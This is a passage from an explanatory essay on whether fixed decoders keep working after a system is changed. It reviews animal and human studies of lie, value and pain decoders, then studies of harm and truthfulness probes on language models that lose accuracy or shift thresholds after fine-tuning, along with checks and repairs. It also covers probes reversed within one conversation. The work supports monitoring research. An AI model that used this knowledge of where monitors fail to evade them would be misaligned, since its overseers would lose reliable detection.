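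Even the corrected decoder may detect mental effort rather than lying. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may do extra mental work to judge whether a message is true, which they need to do only in the deception game. Feng, Hung and Hsieh, in *Detecting spontaneous deception in the brain*, point out that lying was usually harder than telling the truth in earlier experiments, so decoders may have detected the difficulty. They designed their own tasks to make the two equally hard.

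*Mental state decoders* (2024) argues more generally that fMRI decoders can't distinguish the neural mechanism of a mental state from its by-products. A by-product that reliably accompanies lying may be enough to predict lies in an unedited brain, but an edit could make it unreliable.

### When an edit separates lying from selfishness

Suppose a lie decoder's score rises by α when a statement is selfish and by β when it is a lie. Let p be the share of lies that are selfish, and q the share of honest statements that are selfish. On average, lies then outscore honest statements by

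β + α(p − q)

In Lee's deception game, every lie was selfish and every true message was generous, so p was 1, q was 0, and the gap was α + β. Data from that game alone can't show how much of the gap comes from lying. The control game can show this, and its results indicated that β was close to zero for the original decoder.

A hypothetical decoder with α = 1.8, β = 0.2, a standard deviation of 1 and the usual threshold of 2.33, calibrated on a game like Lee's, would have a class separation of 2 and catch 37 percent of lies. If engineers then edited the emulation to be so generous that it lied only to benefit others, p and q would both be 0, the class separation would shrink to 0.2, and the decoder would catch fewer than 2 percent of lies. If they instead made the emulation selfish but scrupulously honest, the decoder would flag 30 percent of its selfish true statements as lies.

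In both cases the neurons represent lying and selfishness exactly as they did before the edit. The decoder fails because lying and selfishness no longer occur together. If α had been 0, neither edit would have affected the decoder.

Motives can be much easier to decode than lies. In *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies*, a classifier used activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, to distinguish opportunities to lie for oneself from opportunities to lie for someone else. It correctly classified 98.6 percent of the brain images, each of which summarized many trials. The researchers then used it to estimate people's hidden motives when a lie would benefit both parties. They had no labels for the true motive in that condition, so they had to assume that the classifier still measured what it had measured in training.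 Applying an old decoder to an edited emulation requires the same kind of assumption.

Lee's correction could also stop working after an edit, since the edit might change which voxels track selfishness. A laboratory could at least check the correction, because the payoffs show whether a choice was selfish. It could also repeat the deception game and identify every lie from the amounts on offer. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the experimenters decided in advance what form a lie could take, and that lies outside the laboratory are more varied.

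### How choices and ratings supply value labels

Researchers can't observe value directly, so they infer it from choices or ask for ratings. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, mice chose between varying amounts of two juices. A curve fitted to their choices gave the ratio of amounts at which a mouse had no preference. If a mouse is equally likely to choose one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B, it values a drop of A three times as much as a drop of B. The fit also estimated how consistent the choices were and whether the mouse favored one side.

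Using labels like these, researchers have found strong value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates* reports that linear decoders predicted monkeys' choices with 80 percent accuracy from as few as ten orbitofrontal neurons.

However, labels based on choices capture only relative value. If both juices lost half their value, the mouse would still choose between them as before. An edit that dulled all of an emulation's desires equally would also leave many of its choices unchanged. A laboratory with only those choices as labels couldn't tell whether a fall in the value decoder's output was correct, though honest ratings could reveal the change.

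### How long value signals last

Value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex seem to drift slowly. *The representation of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex is longitudinally stable* (2024) followed individual cells for up to 40 weeks in mice that chose between juices. Most of the code was stable, and the researchers estimate that the modest drift would not scramble the circuit within a mouse's lifetime. In the smell cortex, by comparison, a fixed classifier was close to chance after 32 days. The orbitofrontal study suggests that a fixed value decoder would last, but it compared each cell's activity and role between sessions and did not test such a decoder.

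*Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices* (Witkowski, Henein and colleagues, 2026) did reuse a decoder on a later day, although it decoded which reward a person expected, not how much they valued it. Thirty hungry people learned that two symbols predicted one food odor, such as orange, and two others predicted another, such as popcorn. The researchers averaged the fMRI patterns for each odor to make two templates. Up to two weeks later, participants saw the symbols again during a different task, and the researchers checked which template the new patterns resembled more.

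In the left lateral orbitofrontal cortex, the patterns resembled the template for the predicted odor more than the template for the other odor. This was still true when the template came from different symbols, so the match wasn't just visual. Differences in how pleasant people found the odors didn't explain it either. When two symbols predicted different odors, the better-matching template also predicted which odor the person would choose, although the strength of this result depended on which voxels the researchers included. Because these results are averages over 30 people and many trials, they show that the old templates still carried information, but not that the templates could reliably identify one person's expectation on one occasion.

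### Eating until a food loses its value

Eating one food until it is no longer appealing is the closest everyday equivalent of editing a preference. The food's value falls, but its identity stays the same and other foods keep most of their appeal. Researchers call this selective devaluation and use it to test whether a neuron responds to a food's value or to its identity. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* describes a typical orbitofrontal neuron in a monkey that drank glucose until it was full. The neuron's response to glucose fell gradually to zero, while its response to blackcurrant juice changed little.

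Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, tested a value decoder across a change in preferences. Two monkeys chose between bundles, each containing up to two drinks in varying amounts. At the start of one test, a monkey valued 0.3 milliliters of grape juice as much as 0.5 milliliters of blackcurrant juice. As the monkey drank both, grape juice lost value faster, and the monkey would give up less and less blackcurrant juice for the same amount of grape.

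The researchers trained a classifier on neural activity recorded before the monkeys were sated to distinguish low-value bundles from high-value ones. Its accuracy fell significantly when they applied it to activity recorded for the same bundles during satiety. This drop appeared while the monkeys looked at the bundles and waited to respond. In the simplest version of the task, where one of the two options was empty, the drop didn't appear when the monkeys chose or when they received the drink.

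The decoder may still have been right despite its lower accuracy. The researchers scored it against the old ranking of the bundles, but bundles that differed mainly in grape juice were now worth about the same to the monkeys, so even a perfect value decoder would have stopped distinguishing them. To find out whether the decoder was still right, the researchers would have had to compare its output with the monkeys' new preferences.

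Responses of individual neurons suggest that it was at least roughly right. Of the 98 neurons that coded the value of the chosen bundle, 82 changed their responses with satiety, and most of the changes matched the new preferences. In one neuron, the peak response to the largest amount of grape juice fell by 75 percent, as expected. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues conclude that the neurons followed the new values without changing their coding rules.

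The same neuron's peak response to blackcurrant juice fell by 29 percent, which is harder to interpret. The choices measured only the value of grape juice relative to blackcurrant, so they don't reveal whether blackcurrant had also lost value or the neuron had become less responsive. If the neuron had become less responsive, a fixed decoder would have underestimated blackcurrant's value. Anticipatory licking doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it stayed almost constant for blackcurrant in one session but decreased during satiety when the researchers pooled many sessions.

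A change in value can also disrupt a decoder meant to read something else, such as an odor's identity. In *Identity-Specific Reward Representations in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Modulated by Selective Devaluation* (2017), hungry people valued two food odors equally and preferred the strong version of each. After eating a meal that matched one of the odors, they switched to the weaker version of that odor but still chose the strong version of the other. In the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, the fMRI patterns that identified the meal's odor had changed, while those for the other odor had not.

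The change in the patterns suggests that a decoder of food identity fitted before the meal would probably have become less accurate for the food the person had just eaten, even though the food's identity was the same. Witkowski's templates for odor identity still worked up to two weeks later, in people who were hungry when they took part. The two studies used different tasks, so their effect sizes can't be compared, but a decoder's age is evidently a poor guide to whether it still works, and one meal may affect its accuracy more than two weeks do.

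A laboratory could try to avoid this problem by choosing a region where value and identity are separate. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making* describes an experiment with sweet and savory odors at two strengths. Patterns in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex distinguished the two odors, while patterns in the medial part reflected how much people valued an odor, regardless of which one it was. A decoder that used the medial patterns would probably be better at tracking an edit to the value of one food, but it could still fail if the edit changed how that region coded value.

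### Identity signals that look like value signals

Someone could easily train a value decoder on the wrong signal in the ventral hippocampus, a region important for emotional behavior. Biane and colleagues recorded individual cells there while mice encountered pleasant and unpleasant stimuli. In *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence*, Mohanta and Tye (2025) write that the cells encoded what each stimulus was, but not its valence, meaning whether it was good or bad in general. For example, the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* reports that sucrose and female urine, which both attract male mice, activated separate groups of cells.

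The researchers also reversed the value of some stimuli by conditioning the mice, but the patterns for those stimuli stayed the same. *Bridging neurobiological mechanisms and translational applications in cognitive science*, a report on a 2025 meeting, adds that the patterns remained stable across days, even after the mice had come to avoid a former reward.

A value decoder could have been trained on these cells before the reversal, with sucrose as the good stimulus and a bitter liquid as the bad one. It could have been highly accurate on held-out trials, because the cells distinguish the two liquids and sucrose was always the better one. After the mice learned to avoid sucrose, the decoder would still have labelled it "good". Nobody appears to have run this test, but the result follows almost directly from the stability of the patterns. A laboratory that checked the recorded cells for drift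 would find none and might wrongly conclude that the decoder was safe to use.

Training on many stimuli would make this mistake less likely. To separate twenty good stimuli from twenty bad ones, the decoder would have to use something the good ones shared or memorize each stimulus. The laboratory could rule out memorization by testing the decoder on new stimuli. Better still, it could include stimuli whose value changed during the calibration period, since these directly separate value from identity.

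Reading a particular pathway instead of a whole region doesn't reliably solve the problem. Cells linked to bad experiences are more common in the ventral hippocampus's projection to the amygdala, which is central to fear, and cells linked to reward are more common in its projection to the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in motivation. But *Emotional shaping of spatial encoding along the dorsal ventral axis* notes that both pathways can switch between driving preference and driving avoidance.

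### Reversing the emotional charge of a memory

*Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram* (Redondo, Kim and colleagues, 2014) came closer to editing a memory. An engram is the physical trace of a memory, and engram cells help to store it. The researchers labelled cells that were active during a good or bad experience by making them produce a light-sensitive protein. They labelled cells in the dentate gyrus of the hippocampus in some mice and in the basolateral amygdala in others. Later they used light to reactivate the labelled cells while the mouse had an experience of the opposite kind. For example, a male mouse with a labelled memory of foot shocks might spend time with females.

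Afterwards, reactivating the hippocampal cells produced the opposite response from before, whether the switch was from bad to good or from good to bad. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that took part in the work, attributes the switch to a change in the strength of the connections between the hippocampal and amygdala cells. The amygdala cells could not be switched this way. Asian Scientist's *Turning Bad Memories Into Good Ones, And Vice Versa?* (2014) reports the researchers' conclusion that the hippocampal part of the memory is neutral and can be tied to either kind of emotion, while the amygdala cells are fixed to one kind.

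Nobody fitted a decoder before the switch and applied it afterwards, so we can again only infer how accurate one would be. Suppose a decoder had learned to output "fear" when the labelled hippocampal cells were active. After the switch, recalling the place would activate the same cells, so the decoder would still output "fear" even though the mouse now liked it there. A decoder that read both fear and reward cells in the amygdala would be more likely to be right, because recalling the place should now activate the reward cells.

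A valence decoder that reads the amygdala could also fail after an emulation is edited. Redondo and colleagues relied on the mouse's own learning to make the change, so the limit they found applies to that learning. Engineers who could set the strength of any synapse in an emulation could get around it by reconnecting the amygdala's fear cells to circuits that drive approach, and a decoder that read those cells would then be wrong.

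Amygdala activity also changes with learning. Favila, Capece Marsico and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous plasticity of amygdala interneurons in associative learning and extinction*, recorded inhibitory cells in the amygdalas of nine mice over four days. The mice learned that a tone predicted a shock and then, when the shocks stopped, that the tone was harmless. Many cells started, stopped or reversed their responses to the tone. Decoders could identify the tones within each day, but not when they were trained in one behavioral state and tested in another.

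This doesn't contradict the finding that amygdala engram cells keep their valence. The tone's meaning had changed, so one would expect it to activate different cells. A decoder of the tone's identity would fail because of that change, but a decoder of fear might correctly follow it. Researchers can't predict which failures to expect without knowing what their decoder reads, and they can't learn that from its accuracy on the original mind.

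The auditory thalamus, which relays sounds to the amygdala and the cortex, gave a different result in a similar experiment. *Single cell plasticity and population coding stability in auditory thalamus* trained decoders on one day of fear learning to distinguish a tone from background activity, then tested them on other days. They were right about 70 percent of the time or more, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This experiment did test decoders across the change, and they could still read a signal close to the senses even though the tone's meaning to the animal had changed between days.

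### Memory edits that act at a distance or after a delay

An edit to one brain region can also change what a decoder reads in another. In *Hippocampal engrams configure prefrontal context representations to guide flexible decisions*, Julian, Kaminsky and colleagues (2026) trained mice to follow different decision rules in different contexts. When the researchers reactivated the hippocampal engram for one context, the mice applied that context's rule, and activity in their medial prefrontal cortex took on that context's pattern.

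A prefrontal context decoder fitted on ordinary trials would therefore probably have output the reactivated context. That output would be wrong about where the mouse was but right about which rule it was following, which is what matters for predicting behavior. The experiment suggests that a decoder in one brain region can remain usable after an intervention in another if the intervention brings back a pattern the brain already produces.

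Some effects of a memory edit may not appear until weeks later. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* (Zaki and Cai, 2024) describes an experiment in which blocking activity in the cortex during learning had no apparent effect on recall over the next few days but impaired it weeks later. The usual explanation is that learning creates "silent" engram cells in the cortex, which don't contribute to recall at first and gradually take over. If engineers damaged such cells in an emulation, the memory could survive the first tests and disappear weeks later. Because lying depends on what the speaker believes, some statements would become lies, or stop being lies, only then.

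### New skills and old activity patterns

Learning can change what a pattern of neural activity means without creating new patterns. Golub and colleagues demonstrated this in *Learning by neural reassociation* (2018), using monkeys that controlled a cursor through a brain-computer interface. The researchers changed the rule that turned neural activity into cursor movement, and the monkeys regained some control within a few hours. They did so mostly by taking patterns they already produced when reaching for one target and using them to reach for another.

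A separate decoder of the monkey's intended target, fitted before this learning, would have made systematic errors afterwards. This is an inference, since the experiment wasn't designed to test such a decoder. The errors would also have been hard to notice, because the monkeys kept to nearly the same set of activity patterns and a monitor for unfamiliar activity would have detected very little.

Longer training produced new activity patterns in *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning* (2019), in which Oby and colleagues gave monkeys several days to master rules that they could not satisfy with their existing patterns. New patterns are easier to detect as unfamiliar than reused ones. An emulation adapting to an edit might first reuse existing patterns and then form new ones, so a monitor for unusual activity could be least useful soon after the edit.

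### Mood and pain decoders

Decoders of mood and pain are the closest existing equivalent to a decoder of how an emulation feels. Researchers have followed some of them for months in people with implanted electrodes. The labels for these decoders come mainly from patients' reports and clinical assessments.

In *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (2023), Alagapan and colleagues treated ten people whose severe depression had not responded to other treatments. Electrodes stimulated an area deep in the frontal lobe, and nine of the ten had improved substantially after 24 weeks. The researchers used recordings from six participants to develop a decoder that distinguished the depressed state from stable recovery.

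This decoder worked across a large change in the brain, but the researchers had trained it on data from both ends of that change. It therefore resembles the multi-day decoder for drifting mouse neurons more than a decoder fitted before an edit. Because people were depressed in the early weeks and well in the later ones, the decoder could in principle have succeeded by detecting a correlate of recovery, how long the stimulation had been on. The evidence against this is valuable but comes from only one participant, who relapsed. The decoder's output moved back toward the depressed pattern weeks before the relapse became clinically apparent, which a decoder of elapsed time would not have done.

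*First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers* (Shirvalkar et al., 2023) reports on four people with chronic nerve pain who rated their pain several times a day for months while electrodes recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Decoders fitted to each person predicted the severity of their chronic pain, mainly from sustained changes in orbitofrontal activity. Brief pain that the researchers caused during a task tended to produce different patterns.

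A decoder of one kind of pain may therefore miss another. If engineers edited an emulation to remove its chronic pain, a chronic-pain decoder could correctly give a low reading while the emulation still suffered in a way the decoder wasn't trained to detect. The study didn't test its decoders before and after an intervention like this. A doctor can ask a living patient whether the pain has gone, and the patient usually has good reason to answer truthfully.

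## Tests of fixed decoders on retrained language models

Language models offer the most direct test so far of whether a decoder still works after an edit. Researchers can record every activation exactly, deliberately change a model's weights, give the old and new versions the same text, and apply the old probe to both. The experiments on animals' preferences and memories lacked at least one of these steps. The test also matters in practice because developers often update a model without updating the probes that monitor it.

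A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a few dozen layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand activations for every token. A probe computes a score from one of these lists, or from an average over several tokens, as a linear decoder does from the activity of neurons. Most of the probes in these studies test for a property of the user's request, such as whether it is harmful.

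Language models differ from brains in ways that limit the comparison. A model's weights don't change while people use it, so the way it encodes information doesn't drift between updates. The same text produces practically the same activations each time, whereas a neuron's firing varies from trial to trial. Each layer also adds its output to a running total that all later layers share, which has no known equivalent in brains and may help keep the coordinates of the activations stable during retraining. Retraining is also unlike many edits to an emulation, since it usually makes small adjustments to very many weights and doesn't add or delete neurons. These studies measure what a deliberate change does to a fixed decoder, but there is no reason to expect the same failure rates in an emulation.

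### How often an update makes a probe inaccurate

Duan trained four kinds of probe on two small public models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Three detected whether a request was harmful, was high-stakes, or contained personal information (the privacy probe). The fourth, the refusal probe, distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound alarming, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

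Duan then applied the probes, unchanged, to up to twelve altered versions of each model. Some versions were quantized, with their weights stored in fewer bits to save memory. Others were fine-tuned, or trained further on new examples. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones that can later be merged into the original weights. QLoRA does the same on a quantized model. With six layers and five probes per layer, this gave 2,520 test cells.

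| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% of cells | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantization did almost no harm to the decoders, probably because it is meant to keep the model's outputs the same. The owners of an emulation might make similar changes, such as storing synapse strengths less precisely to save memory, and these might harm a decoder less than an edit meant to alter behavior.

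Results varied even more between probes than between updates. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57 percent of the cells for privacy, 36 percent for harmfulness, 21 percent for high stakes and 8 percent for refusal. Nearly all of these drops followed fine-tuning. For the fine-tuned models alone, Duan's totals imply a rate of 82 to 86 percent for privacy and 8 to 12 percent for refusal.

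Part of this gap comes from the AUC scale. The refusal probes started with a median AUC of 0.993 and the privacy probes with 0.848. If scores are normally distributed, a refusal probe has to lose 35 percent of its class separation before its AUC falls by 0.05, but a privacy probe has to lose only 19 percent. The scale doesn't explain the whole gap, because the median changes in AUC across all updates correspond to a loss of roughly 8 percent of the separation for refusal and 31 percent for privacy.

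Training a model to remove personal information did the most damage to the privacy probes, but the refusal probes mostly survived training on refusal. An engineer who knew only which behavior each edit was meant to change could not have predicted both results.

In a sample of 42 cells, new probes trained on the altered models recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC, so the models had lost little of the signal. Duan also trained an algorithm to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before anyone tested the updated model. A team that rechecked the 30 percent of probes ranked most likely to fail would find up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than it would using the best simple lookup table. Duan recommends using the algorithm to decide which probes to check first, not to replace checking. To train a similar algorithm, a laboratory with an emulation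 would need a record of many earlier edits and their outcomes.

### Why some probes survive heavy retraining

Tsatsos found almost no loss of AUC after much heavier retraining. A base model has learned only to continue text, and developers turn it into an assistant through further stages called post-training. Tsatsos trained harm probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each model. One was the developer's own assistant, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model.

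The direction from safe to unsafe requests rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of requests from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. In the four DeepSeek models, the old probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation that new probes achieved, while the cosine rule predicts 82 to 86 percent. The data are not precise enough to exclude a moderate loss in any one model, since the widest margin of error for the main test reached −0.045.

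Tsatsos also built 38 directions unrelated to safety from arbitrary labels, such as whether a request began with "How". These rotated by similar amounts, so heavy retraining seems to rotate directions in general.

Duan's and Tsatsos's results conflict less than they appear to. Tsatsos used XSTest, the same set of requests used for Duan's refusal probes, which were the most durable of Duan's four types of probe. If 8 to 12 percent of such probes lose at least 0.05 AUC after fine-tuning, finding no such loss in eight comparisons is unsurprising. Tsatsos's probes started from a lower AUC, between 0.88 and 0.93, because each was tested on kinds of request it had not seen in training. The high starting AUC that protected Duan's refusal probes therefore can't explain Tsatsos's result.

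What the probe detects still doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because Duan's harmfulness probe, which used a different collection of requests, failed in at least half of the fine-tuned cells. The choice of layer may account for some of the remaining difference. Tsatsos used the layers that best separated safe from unsafe requests in the base model, whereas Duan tested six fixed depths. In Shire and Kim's main comparisons, AUC at the best layer never changed by more than 0.006, but at other layers it fell by as much as 0.106. Falls that large were rare, however, and Duan saw losses at most depths, so choosing a good layer probably helps but doesn't guarantee that a probe will keep working.

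How well a probe transfers also depends on which tokens it reads. Duan's probes read the last token of a request in chat format, where the model is about to begin its answer. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the plain request. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared the two kinds of position in six families of models, using probes that detect whether a person or an AI wrote a text. When moved between base and post-trained models, probes that read the text itself lost at most 0.15 in d' on average at any depth. Probes that read the last position before the answer lost between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Many of the text probes were so accurate that a moderate loss would not have shown, but the loss was just as small on short chat messages, which were a harder test.

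This fits Duan's failures and Tsatsos's successes, but nobody seems to have tested both ways of reading with the same probe and the same update. Reading the last token can't be enough to cause failure, since Duan's refusal probes read it and usually kept working.

Less reassuringly, harm probes might last because part of what they detect is a request's wording, which stays the same when the model changes. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes did much better than a classifier that saw only the text's characters, with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 compared with 0.73. On the second set of requests, the probes had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64, so in one model the probe added very little. A lie decoder couldn't rely on wording if the lie used the same words as an honest answer.

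### Thresholds that fail while AUC stays the same

Tsatsos and Duan judged their probes mainly by AUC, whereas Shire and Kim kept both the probe and its threshold fixed. They set each threshold to flag 1 percent of benign requests before the update, then measured how it performed afterwards in 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates. The table shows five of them.

| Update | AUC before and after | Benign requests flagged, relative to before | Harmful requests caught before and after |
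|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to assistant | 0.917, 0.911 | 17 times as many | 40%, 79% |
| OLMo-2 7B, base model to first stage of post-training | 0.973, 0.976 | 5.9 times | 71%, 90% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models | 0.916, 0.916 | 3.2 times | 42%, 57% |
| OLMo-2 7B, last stage of post-training | 0.986, 0.986 | 1.1 times | 83%, 84% |
| Mistral-7B assistant, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978, 0.973 | 0.06 times | 74%, 37% |

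In the first update, the false-positive rate (the share of benign requests flagged) rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. The multiples in the table are averages over 1,000 random splits of the data, so they differ slightly from the ratio of these two figures. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. None of the 18 would have counted as a failure under Duan's criteria.

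The probe raised more false alarms, which operators would soon notice, in ten comparisons, and in all ten it also caught more harmful requests. The Mistral assistant's update from v0.1 to v0.2 is more worrying, because the probe's detection rate halved while false alarms almost disappeared, as in the invented example at the start.

Measuring the overall change in activations doesn't reliably reveal these failures either. When Llama-3 was updated to Llama-3.1, the false-positive rate tripled even though a standard index of similarity between networks, where 1 means a match, was at least 0.993 at every layer.

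Brief training can also harm a decoder's accuracy more than longer training. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model on examples from a safety data set, PKU-SafeRLHF. The false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target after 25 steps and about 10 times after 100 steps. General instruction training for 25 steps raised the rate at the worst layer to only 1.6 times its target. An engineer who edited an emulation in many small steps therefore couldn't assume that each step would have only a small effect on the decoder.

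Even with a new threshold, a probe can perform substantially worse as a safety monitor while its AUC barely changes, because AUC averages over all false-positive rates and safety monitors usually operate at very low ones. Duan's high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUC, but at the threshold that flagged 1 percent of negative examples, the share of positive examples they caught fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

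### Checking a threshold with stored examples

Shire and Kim also tested a check that needs no new labels. It works as follows:

1. Before the update, the operator saves the benign requests that set the threshold, along with the mean and standard deviation of their scores.
2. After the update, the operator runs the same requests through the new model and scores them with the old probe.
3. The operator treats each set of scores as a normal distribution and calculates what share should lie above the threshold.
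4. If the share has at least doubled or at least halved, the operator investigates.

Suppose benign scores initially have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.33 gives an expected false-positive rate of 1 percent. After an update, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.2. The threshold is now (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2, or about 1.5, standard deviations above the mean, so the false-positive rate rises to about 6 percent and the check raises an alarm.

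Shire and Kim tried this check on 156 combinations of model, data set and layer. It cleared 90 percent of the cases in which the false-positive rate had neither doubled nor halved, and flagged 92 percent of the cases in which it had. A rule based on AUC flagged 2 percent of those changed cases. A standard test for any difference between two distributions flagged 97 percent of them, but it also flagged almost half of the other cases. The MINDFUL score for brain-computer interfaces could also give many false alarms.

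The spread of the scores matters as well as their average. A later set of updates included 22 cases in which the false-positive rate had clearly changed. The new mean and standard deviation together predicted the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 17 of these cases, compared with 9 for the new mean alone.

The check covers only one kind of error. It would miss an update that lowered the scores of harmful requests but left those of benign requests alone. It would also be harder to use with a lie decoder. A benign request remains benign whichever model receives it, so its stored label is still right after an update. But a laboratory that stored questions an emulation had answered honestly would have to assume that the edited emulation answered them honestly too.

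### Repairing a probe or its threshold

The easiest repair is to set a new threshold using the new scores of the stored benign requests. In nine comparisons, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A new threshold doesn't always restore detection, however. After the first Mistral update in the table, the probe with its new threshold caught 35 percent of harmful requests, down from 40 percent before the update.

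Repairs that use live requests are riskier because nobody knows how many of those requests are harmful. One method that Shire and Kim tested measures the share of recent requests flagged before the update, then sets a new threshold that flags the same share afterwards. This works if the mix of requests stays the same. When harmful requests rose from 1 to 5 percent of the total, the method raised the threshold to keep the share of flagged requests constant, and it caught only 21 to 23 percent of harmful requests on the main data set. When harmful requests rose to 25 percent of the total, it caught about 4 or 5 percent of them.

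Another method recalculates the mean and spread of every activation, much as mean updating does for a cursor decoder. It worked fairly well on a sample that was half harmful and half benign, like the probe's training data. On live requests, of which 1 percent were harmful, it raised the false-positive rate to between 5 and 24 times the target and was worse than no repair in eight of nine comparisons. The method places the average request midway between the two classes, but almost all live requests are benign. These results support the concern about applying mean updating to a lie decoder when the share of lies changes.

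To realign a probe, researchers run the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fit a map from the new activations to the old ones. Pairing activations this way is much harder with a brain-computer interface, because the brain's earlier state is no longer available to test. A laboratory could do it for an edited emulation by giving the same inputs to a saved copy of the unedited one.

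Duan tested realignment in 216 cells. Of these, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired them all. The standard was lenient, since a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUC or end above 0.70. Typically, though, privacy probes returned to an AUC of 0.85 or 0.86 (originally 0.855), and harmfulness probes to slightly above their original level. When Duan deliberately mismatched the pairs of activations, realignment made the probes much worse, so its success depended on correct pairing.

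Shire and Kim found that realignment kept the AUC high but often left the old threshold wrong. In 27 settings, they tried two kinds of map, ridge regression (linear regression that keeps its coefficients small) and a Procrustes rotation like the one in the factor-analysis method for cursor decoders. The false-positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 settings with ridge regression and in 13 with Procrustes. An operator who realigns a probe therefore needs to check its threshold separately.

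Shire and Kim also summarize two other projects that suggest further limits. One followed two models through post-training and found that label-free realignment often closed much of the gap to a newly trained probe, but sometimes fell short of the new probe and sometimes did worse than the unchanged old probe. The other proves that, for probes that predict a vision model's errors, no correction calculated from unlabelled scores alone can give well-calibrated probabilities after every possible update.

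In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) transferred probes between different models, a larger change than any update. They used six models from four families and fitted the maps between models on 600 neutral sentences. On tasks about the content of a request, such as whether it was unsafe, probes transferred by Procrustes rotation kept at least 94 percent of their advantage over chance.

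More flexible maps reproduced the target model's activations more accurately but transferred the probes less well. Alpman and Altun attribute this to the maps shrinking some directions more than others, which distorts the direction the probe uses. A close fit to the activations is therefore poor evidence that a realignment has repaired the decoder.

They also found that a simpler probe can last longer. A mean-difference probe uses the coding direction itself as its weights. Logistic regression also takes the noise into account and is often more accurate on the original model, but it can rely on faint directions that don't survive the transfer. On XSTest, the mean-difference probes had an AUC of 0.97 after transfer and the logistic probes 0.91. In a test of truthfulness, switching fully to the mean-difference probe lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.87 on the original model but raised it from 0.81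 to 0.82 after transfer. A laboratory that expects to edit an emulation might choose a decoder that is slightly less accurate at first but lasts longer, although this trade-off hasn't been tested on edits to a single model.

### When the information survives but its use changes

A probe can remain accurate about what a model represents while becoming worse at predicting what the model will do. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes distinguished the two well, with a median d' of 1.35 for short chat messages and 2.66 for newspaper articles. The d' of the models' own answers was near zero and often negative, and a negative value means that the models leaned more toward "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. Post-training lowered the d' of the answers by 0.34 on average.

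Laubrock located the change in two of the models by replacing some of one version's activations with those from the other. At the middle layer, replacing the text's activations did not affect the answers, but replacing the activations for the question that followed transferred the change from one version to the other. Post-training had mainly changed how the models used their information about the text, although in one of them it had also changed how the lower layers represented the text.

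Post-training had the opposite effect when models judged whether negated statements were true. Probes could already tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in the base models, but several of those models answered badly, and post-training corrected the answers. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar gap between what probes could decode and what the model answered during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Over 2,400 steps, a model's accuracy on a recall task fell from 59 to 51 percent, while newly fitted probes showed no clear decline. Refitting the probes tests whether the information is still in the model, not whether a fixed probe would still work.

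An edit to an emulation could have the same effect. Suppose a value decoder reads an early estimate of how good an option is, and engineers change only the circuits that turn such estimates into choices. The estimate and the decoder's output would be the same as at calibration, but the emulation might no longer choose the option. A test of whether the old signal was still present would not reveal this.

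### Reversals within a single conversation

Some probes fail even when the weights don't change. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights, to distinguish true from false answers to factual yes-or-no questions. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the probe gave false answers higher scores than true ones. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

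This first probe might have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a second one on examples with and without the opposite-day instruction. This second probe had to rely on a signal for factual answers that was the same in both. They tested it during two longer conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and another in which the model endorsed the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma had not generated either conversation, but the researchers placed them before the questions as though it had taken part.

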